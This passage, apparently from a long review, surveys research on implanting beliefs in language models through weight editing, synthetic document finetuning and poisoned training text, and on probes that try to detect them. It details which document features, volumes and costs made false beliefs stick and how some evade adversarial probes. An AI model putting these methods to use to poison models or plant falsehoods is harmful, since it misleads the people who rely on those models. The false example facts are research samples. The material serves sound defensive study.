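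The missing source also makes it unclear whether a model should accept the change. Developers want to correct any belief, but they also want models to resist falsehoods from untrustworthy people. Current tests don't separate these two aims. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the pattern ROME leaves in the weights can reveal which layer and relation someone edited. That would help an investigator find the edit, but it doesn't give the model a reason to believe or doubt what the edit added.

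Whether an edited belief is reliably formed depends on the people who choose the edit, just as it depends on the people who select the text when a belief comes from selected training text. ROME can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome as easily as in Paris. Most tests of editing replace true answers with false ones, but Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that correcting a model's mistakes is harder than adding new ones. These tests may therefore overstate how well editing would work on Marwitz's birthplace.

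### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues measured how far an edited model departs from rational revision by using artificial data for which they could calculate the correct answer. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and made some properties depend on others. For example, a person's place of education affected their likely occupation, and their birthplace affected their likely citizenship. The sentences sometimes contradicted one another, but the most probable answer was also the most frequent. An 83-million-parameter model trained on this text learned more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

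The ideal reasoner was a Bayesian model that counted the same sentences. For a basic property such as a person's school, it calculated

P(school) = (1 + number of sentences naming that school) / (sum of the same quantity over all schools).

Suppose there are three possible schools, and eight sentences name the first and none name the others. The first school then has a probability of 9/11, or 82%. The reasoner finds the probability of an occupation by averaging its probability given each school, weighted by how likely the person is to have attended that school.

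Hase and colleagues made up for the missing evidence by treating each edit as a fixed amount of evidence. In one version, an edit counted as 1,000 new sentences. If those sentences named the second school in the example, the probability of that school would rise to 1,001/1,011, or 99%, and the probabilities of the person's possible occupations would change accordingly. The researchers then edited the language model by fine-tuning it with a rank-one change to its weights, which works about as well as ROME. They compared the edited model's answers with the ideal reasoner's.

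The table covers the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation.

| Question | Agreement with the ideal reasoner before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation, for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation, for another subject | 98% | 98% |

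The edits changed the targeted facts and left other subjects alone, but they almost never had the right effect on the dependent fact. In one case, the researchers changed the model's stored school for a woman named Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. The model also did not give a high probability to the statement that the sentence about her new school "is true".

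Unlike the tower's country, these dependent facts were only probable, so they cover something Cohen and colleagues did not test. But the model was very small, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. It also broke basic rules of logic even before the edits, so the edits can't be the only reason for its incoherence.

### Does the edited model believe it?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree, and a state can meet one without meeting the others.

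Accuracy requires the model's representation of truth to be mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise, its beliefs couldn't help explain why it performs well. This standard applies to the representation as a whole, not to each belief, so it allows a false belief about the tower. If a probe correctly read the model's views on hundreds of other landmarks and also classified "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as something the model took to be true, that one false claim would not make the representation inaccurate. ROME's small effect on similar subjects suggests that the edited model could meet this standard.

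To be coherent, the representation must roughly obey logic and probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. The edited model handles rewording well but has more trouble with negation. If it places the tower in Rome, it shouldn't complete "The Eiffel Tower is not in" with "Rome". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested editing methods with negated questions and concluded that most of their apparent success was "illusory", because the edits created shortcuts to the target word instead of changing what the model knew. A model that answers "Rome" whether or not the question contains "not" has learned an association with the tower that barely qualifies as a belief about where it is. Methods for detecting beliefs can also fail on negation. Herrmann and Levinstein found that adding negated sentences reduced the accuracy of one kind of probe from over 80% to between 40% and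 60%, so a bad result may be due to the probe.

Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. Researchers could test this by training a probe on claims about plants and numbers, then applying it to the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the probe classified "The Colosseum is in Rome" as true but not the edited claim, the edit would have produced the intended output without making the model represent the claim as it usually represents true ones. Meng and colleagues measured the model's outputs and did not run this test. A failure wouldn't be decisive, because Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that models may represent truth differently even for positive and negative statements about cities. They also regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement, since researchers can't easily study beliefs that a model stores differently for each subject.

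Use requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output. A model that believed the tower was in Rome should leave it out of a plan for a day in Paris. If researchers then altered the internal state to represent the claim as false, the tower should return to the plan. The edited model placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica, which is some evidence of use, but its poor results on two-step questions are evidence against it. The problem is easier to see in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *CRANE* (2026) studied such models with image input and found "spurious success" that standard tests had missed because they did not examine the reasoning. *Believe It or Not* reports that facts implanted with AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method, also lacked depth.

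By these standards, the edited model has at most a partial belief that the tower is in Rome. Lack of evidence isn't what prevents a full belief, because Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must change rationally over time, and they hesitate to require this when training changes the weights. A better editing method could therefore give a model a coherent, firmly held belief that the tower is in Rome, even if the model had never encountered evidence for it.

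## Documents written to teach a false fact: how deep the belief goes and whether credibility matters

Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome gives it a new answer but no reason to accept it. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers instead have one language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a chosen claim as true, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary web pages. If the claim is false, the errors in the documents are fully coherent, since they all support the same claim.

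In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues used this method to study how deeply a model can believe something false. They define belief depth as the extent to which an implanted claim generalizes to related questions, survives scrutiny and challenge, and is represented internally like genuine knowledge. A model can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. The same is true of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, which partly inspired the definition.

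### Twenty-four false facts

The researchers wrote 24 false facts and sorted them into four grades according to how plausible a model was likely to find them.

| Grade | Example | What the fact contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the model's training text |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports of recent events |
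| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance | Basic science or history |

One of the egregious false facts was that professional bakers use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract in their cakes and bake them at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F.

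For each false fact, the researchers had a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. This reduces the problem Hase and colleagues raised about the Eiffel Tower, where one false sentence was compatible with several different histories. If gravity follows a different law, for example, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 sets of instructions to convince the model, and the researchers used the most effective one. For editing, they broke the description of the fact into single-sentence changes, such as replacing 350°F with 450°F, and applied them with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained a separate model for each fact on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Generating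 the documents for one fact cost about $80.

### Using the fact and defending it

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that number in related tasks as well as repeat it. Slocum and colleagues therefore set it tasks to which the temperature was only indirectly relevant. They asked for smart oven code, advice on temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false story or the truth. The researchers left out unclear answers, so the scores may make the models' beliefs look more settled than they were.

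The prompted models and the models trained on documents used most of the false facts in such tasks, whereas the models edited with AlphaEdit usually didn't. The main exception was egregious facts, which the models used less often in practical tasks such as writing code. Some beliefs also affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, after learning the false law of gravity, a model changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

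High scores for events after the cutoff are less impressive, because the original model often favored the false version too. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions these events hadn't happened.

The results of prompting and training on documents differed much more when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a text containing the false fact and asked what was wrong with it. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious facts.

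One of the false facts was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022, by 52% to 48%. They actually rejected it. When told that it had been trained on something false, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed. The prompted model correctly answered that it had failed. In the debate, the model trained on documents defended its answer with details from the invented story, such as high turnout in rural counties.

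Results were more mixed for egregious falsehoods. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When models had to choose between full descriptions of the false world and the real one, neither prompting nor training on documents made them reliably choose the egregious falsehoods. Schwitzgebel would call these in-between cases of belief.

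The models trained on documents don't seem to have been pretending. The researchers told the original model to pretend that the false facts were true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The original model often stopped pretending, but the models trained on documents kept giving the false answer for subtle facts and for events before the cutoff.

Documents in the prompt changed the models' answers more than arguments did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, belief in the false facts fell substantially. But a search result supporting the falsehood moved the original model about as easily in the other direction. The fall therefore probably reflects a general tendency to accept detailed documents in the prompt, so it is a poor measure of how well the model can recognize good evidence.

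### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models might detect that something is wrong as they write out intermediate steps. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tried four ways of making it think for longer. They asked for up to 30 steps, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, told it to reason as if it had up to a full working day, and forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. Each time, they also told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and consistent with other facts.

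None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the false facts. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. In one answer about cakes, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice, compared it with 450°F, and chose 450°F. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases for any fact. These changes were usually toward the truth on egregious false facts and toward the falsehood on more plausible ones.

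That pattern makes sense if a model can only check a claim against other things it has learned. It has learned much that conflicts with a false law of gravity, but probably very little that would reveal whether a particular golfer rejected an offer. More reasoning can't supply the missing evidence, but it could still help with facts like the baking temperature. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question firmly held beliefs. Future training might teach them to do so, but greater ability alone didn't protect the models tested. In families ranging from one to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones, and GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, believed them particularly strongly.

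### Two kinds of truth probe

A model could learn to act as if cakes bake at 450°F while still representing the claim as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on each altered model's activations for 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether a named airline was a company or a plant. Then they applied the probe to pairs of statements about the implanted fact, one true and one false. They counted a pair as evidence of belief only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

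Most facts passed this standard probe, whether the researchers had implanted them by prompting or by training on documents. Only the most egregious did badly. But under pressure, prompted models often abandoned facts that had passed, so the probe can't establish a lasting belief on its own. It may show only that the model currently treats the claim as true.

The researchers also ran a more demanding test, which they call adversarial probing. They train the standard probe only on ordinary truths and falsehoods, but they train the adversarial probe on implanted facts as well, so it can pick up any feature that marks them as implanted. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects that they had not trained the model on. They trained the probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the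 remaining one, and repeated this for each subject.

The adversarial probe detected the subtle and egregious falsehoods, but it missed every false event dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The falsehoods it missed were linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, meaning the researchers found no single direction in the model's activations that separated them from truths across subjects. A more complicated classifier might still separate them.

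The likely reason is that the model had little or nothing stored that conflicted with the most plausible false facts. If all it has learned about Indonesia's application is that Indonesia withdrew it, the claim is false only because of what happened in Indonesia, and nothing inside the model needs to reflect that. An egregious claim conflicts with a lot of other text, and this conflict can leave a trace in the model. The researchers examined the features that the adversarial probe relied on and found some that respond to conspiracy theories and false geographical claims, and others that respond to hypothetical situations.

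But a trace isn't necessarily a sign of disbelief, because the probe also used features related to how normal or surprising something is, and the synthetic documents contained words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The researchers had included true implanted facts to stop the probe from merely recognizing synthetic training material. When they removed those facts, the probe detected more of the events from before the cutoff but still missed all the later ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied five implanted facts, including the cakes and the Kansas vote, and found that using fewer documents or mixing in more ordinary text weakened the traces. These changes also affected how strongly the models believed the facts, so researchers can't easily remove the traces without changing the belief.

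### Real institutions, invented ones or none

Synthetic documents often name people and institutions that support the false claim. For example, one generated text about cakes cited the Culinary Institute of America. If models learn more from sources that look reliable, removing such names should weaken their belief in the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work on implicit meta-learning led Slocum and colleagues to test this. They had Claude revise the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible, and then trained models on each version.

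| Change to the documents | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions replace invented ones | No strong effect |
| Believable invented people and institutions | No strong effect |
| No affiliations or other signs of credibility, real or invented | No strong effect |
| Everyday language replaces technical language | Somewhat lower on some tests |

The last result may have little to do with credibility. Belief fell most on the test in which models compared full descriptions of the false and real worlds, and those descriptions were highly technical. A model trained on everyday language may have found them less familiar. Rewriting the language also changed far more of each document than replacing names did, and often made it more generic. Li and colleagues' finding that models favor formal prose fits the result but doesn't show which explanation is right.

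It is harder to explain why the names made no difference when the tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments did. Perhaps this is because a name inside a text, unlike a tag, doesn't label the text's source. The Culinary Institute of America didn't publish the generated document that cited it, and a careless website can cite a famous school as easily as a good textbook can. During pretraining, such citations may have been a poor guide to whether a page agreed with other pages.

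That can't be the whole explanation, because labels on the documents themselves also did little to reduce belief. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that somebody had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. Some versions also identified the false claims, and one attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". Belief fell only for egregious facts. The models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy when asked directly, but training on them still changed what the models believed.

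A news report on later experiments, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes the same problem with documents attributed to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. One false claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal in the 100 meters. Models trained on documents that repeatedly denied the claim still expected him to beat an ordinary runner by a huge margin. Stating the correct fact, that Noah Lyles had won the gold, reduced belief more, but models still believed the study's six false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

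The more convincing explanation is that all the documents agreed with each other. In the tag experiments, a model could reduce its loss by discounting text with the unreliable tag. Here, accepting that cakes bake at 450°F made every document easier to predict, whether it cited a real school or no one, so training did not favor learning less from any of them. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, two news outlets contradicted each other, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, newspapers contradicted novels, so in both cases the model had to favor one version.

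Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining, in which a model reads many sources that disagree about many subjects and might gradually learn which to trust. A short period of training on one claim doesn't allow this, and could override habits the model learned earlier. But fine-tuning alone can't be the obstacle, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found their effect in fine-tuned models. Batch size is also an unlikely explanation, because the effect faded with large batches and Slocum and colleagues typically used only eight documents per update.

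The tag effect was also small, and 40,000 documents may have pushed belief so high on the easier tests that a small difference couldn't be detected. But the change to everyday language did lower belief on a harder test, so there was some room for a difference. A more informative experiment would train a model on two sets of documents that disagree about the baking temperature, with only one set citing real institutions, and then swap the citations between the sets. The existing result shows that credibility matters little when nothing contradicts the false claim. If four hundred websites agree that Marwitz was born in Graz, a model will probably believe them about equally whether or not they cite a real archive.

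Models did not come to believe false facts when the researchers trained them on conversations instead of documents and began each conversation by stating that the facts were false and that the model must pretend to believe them. When the researchers later removed this instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. This resembles the distinction between imagining and believing. The same instruction in an ordinary document reduced belief but did not fully prevent it, so labeling a web page as fiction may not fully prevent a model trained on it from believing its claims.

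### What made the belief stronger

Slocum and colleagues started one experiment with poor documents, which contradicted the intended story, stated the false fact vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story and stating the fact more directly each helped substantially to instill the belief. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. Before training, Llama rated many of the finished documents as highly artificial, but it still came to believe what they claimed.

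Training on more varied documents made the belief more general. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. In the least varied version, the documents were all paraphrases of the same description. Models trained on this version did about as well as others when asked directly about the fact, but much worse on questions about its consequences, so a test that only asks for the fact would miss most of the benefit of variety. Zucchet and colleagues likewise found that models needed some variety in phrasing to learn facts about people.

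Models usually came to believe the false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Further documents continued to strengthen belief in egregious facts. Training repeatedly on far fewer documents worked for the more plausible facts, but less well for egregious ones. One egregious fact claimed that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to tell reviewers to skip code. Belief in it was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

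A fact's plausibility before training also predicted success well. The researchers measured plausibility by the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, which explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. The original model's own plausibility ratings predicted success much less well. A model's existing knowledge therefore gives it some protection against false documents, but only on subjects it already knows about, so it would have little protection against a false birthplace for Marwitz.

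### False facts in the prompt

Prompting did poorly in these tests because models dropped the false facts under pressure. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact that appeared in a marked field of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts and some true ones, putting each document's fact in the field. They then filled the field with false facts the model had not been trained on.

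An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Some versions added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt.

To test how firm the belief was, the researchers asked the model whether the false fact was accurate, then told it twice, without further evidence, that reliable sources said the opposite. The belief counted as firm only if the model asserted the fact at the start and still asserted it after both rebuttals.

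| Model | Conversations in which it held the false fact |
|---|---|
| Original model with the fact in its prompt | 0.6% |
| After training on documents with facts in the prompt | 47% |
| After additional reinforcement learning | 55% |

The original model's score includes conversations in which it rejected the fact immediately, so it doesn't show how often the model first accepted the fact and then gave it up. The trained models held on to the fact much more often, but a model fine-tuned on documents about one particular fact did so more often still. Facts about events after the knowledge cutoff are easy to implant through documents, but stating them in the prompt worked less well. A model that has learned nothing about such an event tends to attribute the fact to the prompt, so its answer doesn't count as belief.

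Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They converted its internal states into words with a refinement of the logit lens from Pham and colleagues' experiment, then counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten strongest. In the original model, the average count was 0.534 after it read a false fact in the field and 0.007 after a true one. In the trained model, the counts were 0.013 for the false fact and 0.010 for the true one, so it showed hardly any sign of treating them differently.

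This supports the behavioral results, but training had made such words rarer in general. For false statements in the prompt but outside the field, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because it rewarded almost the same behavior that the researchers then used to measure belief. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. A larger model with 27 billion parameters also acted on the false facts about 90% of the time, but it was mostly following the prompt openly, and it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

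Even if the method worked perfectly, the weights would store only the habit of believing the field, not the fact itself. The model would resemble Lackey's Quinn, who believes everything Kevin tells him. Its beliefs would be as reliable as the person who filled in the field.

Learning a false fact also seems to make a model more likely to accept unfamiliar, invented names as real, even names that never appeared in the false documents. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various entities were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the Ondari River and the composer Ivo Petranek. On average, the original model gave the invented entities a 0.8% probability of being real. In models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact, the average rose to 34.3%. In the model trained to believe facts in its prompt, it rose only to 11.6%. All the models still recognized the real entities.

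### True facts taught in the same way

Synthetic document finetuning can implant true claims as well as false ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted both for their adversarial probes, and a true fact should be as easy to implant as a false one that the model finds equally plausible. True facts are usually easier to implant because they are consistent with most of what the model has already learned. But a surprising truth can be less plausible to the model than a falsehood. The original model often found it more plausible that the Assad regime hadn't fallen, so developers would have had to overcome that expectation to teach it the truth, and it could have helped someone spreading the false version.

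Belief depth therefore measures how firmly a model holds a belief, not whether the belief was reliably formed. Here, as in editing, reliability depends on how people choose the claim. Suppose developers who check every claim carefully train a model on 40,000 varied documents that give Marwitz's birthplace as Görlitz, while someone else copies Graz from the fan site and trains a second model in the same way. The second model should hold its false belief about as firmly as the first holds its true one. Since little else the models have learned bears on her birthplace, even an adversarial probe probably couldn't distinguish the true belief from the false one.

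## False posts about the Australian bushfires: when a correct answer hides a changed belief

*Believe It or Not* tested belief depth with practical tasks and challenges as well as direct questions. In many other studies of false training text, researchers only ask the model about the altered fact, and so assume that its answer shows how it will use that fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this assumption in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using false statements about capital cities and a real piece of misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020. Their prompts contained no triggers, which are special phrases that some attackers use to bring out a behavior they have trained into a model.

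### A real number and a false story

In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had made more than 180 arrests for arson. But according to the police update that Tian and Rizoiu use as their reference, police had taken legal action against 183 people since early November, which in some cases meant only a caution, and had charged 24 people over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The posts presented the number of people who had faced any legal action as the number of arrests for arson.

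Tian and Rizoiu further trained a small model on one of three sets of text: the false posts, the same posts with their errors corrected, or neutral passages. (The main text of the paper calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix describes Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.) They trained three models on each set and kept the amount of text and the position of the passages the same. The false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. Any further training can change a model's answers, so only differences from the other models can be attributed to the false posts. Every set also included accurate passages that gave 183 as the number of people facing legal action, so a model could mention 183 without having learned it from the posts.

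The researchers then asked for summaries, interpretations, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the 12 prompts stated the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that did not mention arson. The effect varied between the three models, with the claim appearing in 2, 5 and 8 of their 12 answers.

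Only seven of the 15 assertions gave 183 as the number of people police had arrested for arson. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. Searching the answers for "183" would therefore have missed more than half of the assertions.

To find out which part of the posts taught the models the false story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Each row of the table covers 12 answers from three models.

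| Number in the training passages | What the passages say happened | Answers asserting arrests for arson | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over allegedly deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges over allegedly deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Models learned the story from the wording, whether or not the number was right, and it displaced the accurate account. Models that had read about arrests never described people as charged, while models that had read about charges did so in at least half of their answers. But training on accurate passages did not reliably produce accurate answers either. Models trained on the correct number and wording gave the complete claim in only one answer in 12.

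### Decisions that depend on the number

In another test, the researchers asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure of 24 is below both thresholds, while 133 and 183 are above both. Between an early point in training and the end, the models trained on the false posts almost stopped answering 183, which fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3, but they still usually gave a number that was too large. Of the 22 replies that had been 183, 15 changed to 133, and the total number of wrong results across the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86.

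The false posts explain only some of these errors. Models with neutral training also gave wrong results in 68 of 96 cases, up from 55 earlier in training, and those trained on corrected posts did so in 48. No model gave the right number at the end. The evidence from the summaries is stronger, because the controls hardly ever claimed that people had been arrested for arson.

### Guessing the capital

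A summary can go wrong in many ways, so Tian and Rizoiu also designed a game in which they could trace each decision to specific answers. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered country, and trained matched models on the true versions. The training text never mentioned the game.

Each round uses eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others. A fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities. Every city has its own pattern of correct answers, and any two patterns differ on four of the seven questions. The program chooses the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single mistake can't change the result.

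For France, four of the questions name either Paris or Berlin but not both. If the model answers three of these as if Berlin were the capital, Berlin fits the answers better than Paris. If it answers two as if Berlin were the capital and two as if Paris were, the program may choose either city, or even a third that fits the answers equally well.

The table compares results from the game with results from direct questions for five of the eight models. For the direct questions, the researchers checked whether the model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one.

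| Model | False capital preferred on direct questions | False capital chosen in the game, after true training | The same, after false training | True capital chosen in the game, after true training | The same, after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
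| Gemma 2 (9B) | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

All the models seem to have accepted the false capitals almost completely when asked directly, but they mostly didn't act on them in the game. Qwen3.5 still chose the true capital on 96.1% of boards, so judging by its direct answers would greatly exaggerate how far the false belief had spread. The damage also varied between models that looked the same on direct questions. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 percentage points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so many of its new errors were choices of other cities.

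### What a correct answer can hide

A direct question can also make a true belief seem more reliable than it is. When Tian and Rizoiu used 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). Someone who only asked direct questions would conclude that the false statements had failed to change the models' beliefs in these cases. But in the game, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one on 26 of the 375 boards for these countries, while two models trained only on true statements differed in this way on about three. The next larger model switched on 12 boards, compared with a difference of one or two between models trained only on true statements.

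This happened because a direct question shows which answer is more probable but not by how much. Before the false training, the smallest model gave the true capitals in these cases about a hundred million times the probability of the false ones, averaged per token. Afterwards the ratio was about 1.16, so the model still favored the true answer but had very little preference left to carry over into questions with different wording. In the cases that failed the direct test, the false capital was more probable by a similarly small ratio, about 1.35. A pass and a failure could therefore reflect nearly the same state, and the changes in the game were about equally common in both groups.

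Comparing probabilities can also give the wrong idea of what a model will write. In a separate test, one trained version of Llama named a false capital in 17 answers. In ten of them, it gave the true capital a higher probability when the researchers compared the two names directly. No model they tested stated the true answer while giving the false one a higher probability.

A model can answer some questions correctly without using the altered fact. When asked only for France's currency, one version of Qwen correctly answered the euro, which it can recall without involving the capital. When asked to name the capital first, it answered London and then the pound sterling. Only four questions, all put to one model, met every condition the researchers had set for a clear example. But across 231 questions of this kind, models gave the false city's currency or other property 63 times when they had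 to name the capital first and once when they didn't.

A developer who has corrected a model's answer about where Helene Marwitz was born should therefore also ask the model for something that depends on her birthplace, such as a program note about how her childhood shaped her music.

### Teaching the truth again

A model doesn't necessarily recover once the false statements stop. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training some of the models on text that left out the altered countries, the number of answers beginning with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, but in one experiment it left the models much worse at the game.

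The models in that experiment had 1.5 billion parameters, and false statements had replaced all the true ones about certain countries. After correction, they preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but chose it on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Matched models that had received the same correction but had never been exposed to the false statements chose the true capital on 88.4% of boards.

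The correction seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer yes-or-no questions, and the earlier false training had made them vulnerable to this damage. Their answers to these questions had become almost uninformative. It would be wrong to conclude that the corrected models still believed the false capitals, because they chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They also failed on questions that listed the true and false capitals together, where the answer is the same whichever one the model believes.

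The finding may not generalize. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction. Llama and Gemma models that had never read the false statements also lost the ability to make some of the decisions, so the researchers couldn't attribute the loss to misinformation.

### Varying the share of false text

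Further training on recent web pages usually exposes a model to both true and false versions of a claim. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested the effect of varying the proportions. The study paired 52 well-established facts with plausible false answers, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, or a ball instead of a puck as what hockey players hit. Both versions were rewritten as encyclopedia entries, news, forum posts, academic prose and social media posts. The researchers then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on this text, with the false version making up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of it. The false texts were consistent with each other, so every one about the fastest animal named the tiger.

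They measured a model's preference as

ΔLL = log p(true answer | prompt) − log p(false answer | prompt).

If a model gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.6 and "tiger" 0.1, ΔLL is about 1.8. If training reverses the two probabilities, ΔLL becomes about −1.8. The last column of the table uses a similar difference for the first token of each answer, averaged over the 52 facts.

| Share of false text | Answers giving the false version, all model sizes | Average preference for the truth at the last layer, 3B model |
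|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | About +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Over 55% | −7.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, shares of false text from 50% to 100% changed more than 55% of answers, but the detailed results show this only for shares of 90% and above. Most of the change was from true answers to false ones. About 25 to 35% of answers continued to give neither the true nor the false version, so the models didn't become noticeably more hesitant as the false text increased. Preferences for particular facts often stayed stable for a long time during training and then changed quickly.

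### Late layers, other prompts and Russian

Churina and colleagues used the logit lens to follow these preferences through the 36 layers of the 3B model. When at least half the text was false, the change appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36. In the cheetah example, the retrained model still favored the cheetah at layer 24, but by the last layer it strongly favored the tiger. Pham and colleagues also found that conflicts between two biographies affected mainly the last few layers. In the 3B model, though, the preference for the okapi over the zebra as the striped relative of the horse appeared as early as layer 9.

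The researchers also replaced the retrained model's internal state at particular layers with that of a model without the false belief. This restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best near the end of the network. This is partly expected because a state from one of the last layers already contains most of the other model's answer. The result doesn't show that the truth was still stored in the earlier layers, where the average preference for either answer was close to zero.

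The evidence that the false beliefs carried over to other prompts is less clear than the paper suggests. The paper gives one model's replies to ten versions of the hockey question, taken when the model's answer had first changed. Five replies mentioned a ball, several others described a hard rubber disc, which is a puck, and one said only that the job was "done and dusted". The original model was also inconsistent. It correctly answered "puck" to the direct question, but said no when asked whether the object was a puck and chose "hockey stick" in a multiple-choice version. Since the model couldn't handle some of these prompts beforehand, it is hard to say what they reveal about a changed belief.

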